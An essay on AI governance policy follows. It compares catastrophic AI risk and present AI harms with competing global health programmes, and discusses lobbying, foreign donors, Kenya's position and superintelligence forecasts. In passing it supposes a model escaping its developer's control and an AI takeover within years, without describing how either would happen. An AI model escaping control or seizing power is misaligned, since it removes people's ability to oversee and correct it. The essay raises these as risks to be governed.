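Unlike pathogens, AI companies can hire lobbyists, so tobacco is a better comparison. Balabanova and colleagues mention how aggressively companies market it in poorer countries, along with fattening processed food. A cancer charity and a heart charity may compete for donations, but both gain from a tobacco tax. Similarly, the same AI company may release a chatbot that harms a teenager and train a model that could escape its control. A law that makes the company open its records to auditors can help with both problems, so the two AI camps are less likely to compete over legislation than disease programmes are to compete with each other. This is partly why both camps opposed the ban on state AI laws in 2025.

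The companies, however, can try to influence which danger legislators deal with first. They are likely to favour whichever agenda would burden them less at the time. Critics of the extinction debate expect them to favour a focus on distant dangers, and they might if that only meant a duty to publish a safety plan for future models, which is cheap to meet. But a ban on training those models could destroy the business, and a company facing one might prefer to offer age checks and break reminders for its chatbots.

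They also have growing means to do so. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu as writing that the wealth and political influence of AI leaders have multiplied "astronomically". He asks whose objectives today's misbehaving models are failing to meet. He thinks the problem is "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, so his concern about the companies' power does not depend on the forecasts that divide the two camps.

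AI companies also employ many of the people who study the dangers of their products, as if a cigarette maker ran the leading lung cancer laboratory. An executive can move staff from work on one kind of harm to work on the other without asking anyone. Competition between catastrophic risk and present harms is therefore more likely inside a company, which controls the budget for both, than in a legislature, where advocates on both issues face the companies as a shared opponent.

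### Who pays and who decides

Much of the competition in health arose because poor governments depended on rich ones. Balabanova and colleagues cite growing evidence that foreign aid displaces a country's own health spending, especially in countries borrowing from the International Monetary Fund. They add that some donors have more influence than others because of their money or their position in the world, for example if they also help defend the country. A health minister who depends on such donors may have to accept an HIV programme even if she would rather have clinics. One of the donors Lal interviewed said that health ministries had been redesigned to deal with global health institutions.

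National laws and company policies govern most AI. California's legislature did not need a donor's permission to pass one law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots in autumn 2025. Companies pay most of the cost of obeying these laws, so the two concerns are less likely to compete for public money than disease campaigns and primary care are. Legislators' time and enforcement staff are still limited, but voters can complain to the people who allocate them, which Rwandans could not do with American aid officials.

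Philanthropy could bring back some of the old problem. If foundations pay for independent testing of AI models, a government may see no need to pay for its own, just as some health ministries spent less when aid arrived. If the foundations left, rich governments could replace the money more easily than Rwanda could.

Countries without a leading AI company are in a weaker position. Kenya can pass laws on misinformation, but it has little say over how a Californian company trains its models, so it depends partly on international talks. Rich governments have the most influence in those talks, as they do over aid. If they fill the agenda with superintelligence, the harms that matter most to Kenyans may have to wait. For such countries, catastrophic risk and present harms are at least as likely to compete as disease campaigns and primary care were.

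### How much time there is

General institutions take a long time to build. After ten years, Liberia's surveillance system still could not control an epidemic. If Paul Christiano is right that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years, new courts and inspectorates will come too late to prevent one. Nigeria's polio centre, which was ready for Ebola in 21 months, would be a better model.

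Other forecasters expect slower progress. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects more modest advances, such as robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He is not hostile to the technology, and he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

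Regulators who started now could use the years to 2040 to train inspectors, test an incident register and learn from mistakes. Most of what they built to deal with discrimination or fraud would be in place before full automation. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that people should treat AI as a normal technology unless something breaks the pattern, such as systems that improve themselves, and that no single laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If so, general institutions have time to adapt, and the two agendas are less likely to compete because each can use what is built for the other. Competition is more likely if Christiano is right, since both agendas would need the same few experts and ministers immediately.

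The forecasts are closer than the dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that governments need a realistic plan in either case. A 20% chance is far too high for someone worried about extinction to ignore. It also leaves an 80% chance of having more time to build institutions, which is a good reason to start.

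Forecasts also change. A 2025 episode of Patel's podcast with Erdil had the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades" (AGI is AI that can do whatever people can). AGI may not mean the same thing as full automation, but the heading suggests that Erdil's expected date has moved several years earlier. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

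Balabanova and colleagues suggest planning for both possibilities by sequencing the two approaches. A narrow programme can go first where general services are very weak, if its managers design it to start wider changes. An institute for testing dangerous models could, for example, train staff who later move to other regulators. But the later step may never come, as with the polio officials who neglected routine vaccination because eradication always seemed close. Funders who put off work on present harms because of a three-year forecast could make the same mistake by renewing the forecast every three years. They could guard against this by setting a date now, such as the end of 2029, after which they will pay for the general institutions whatever the newest forecast is.
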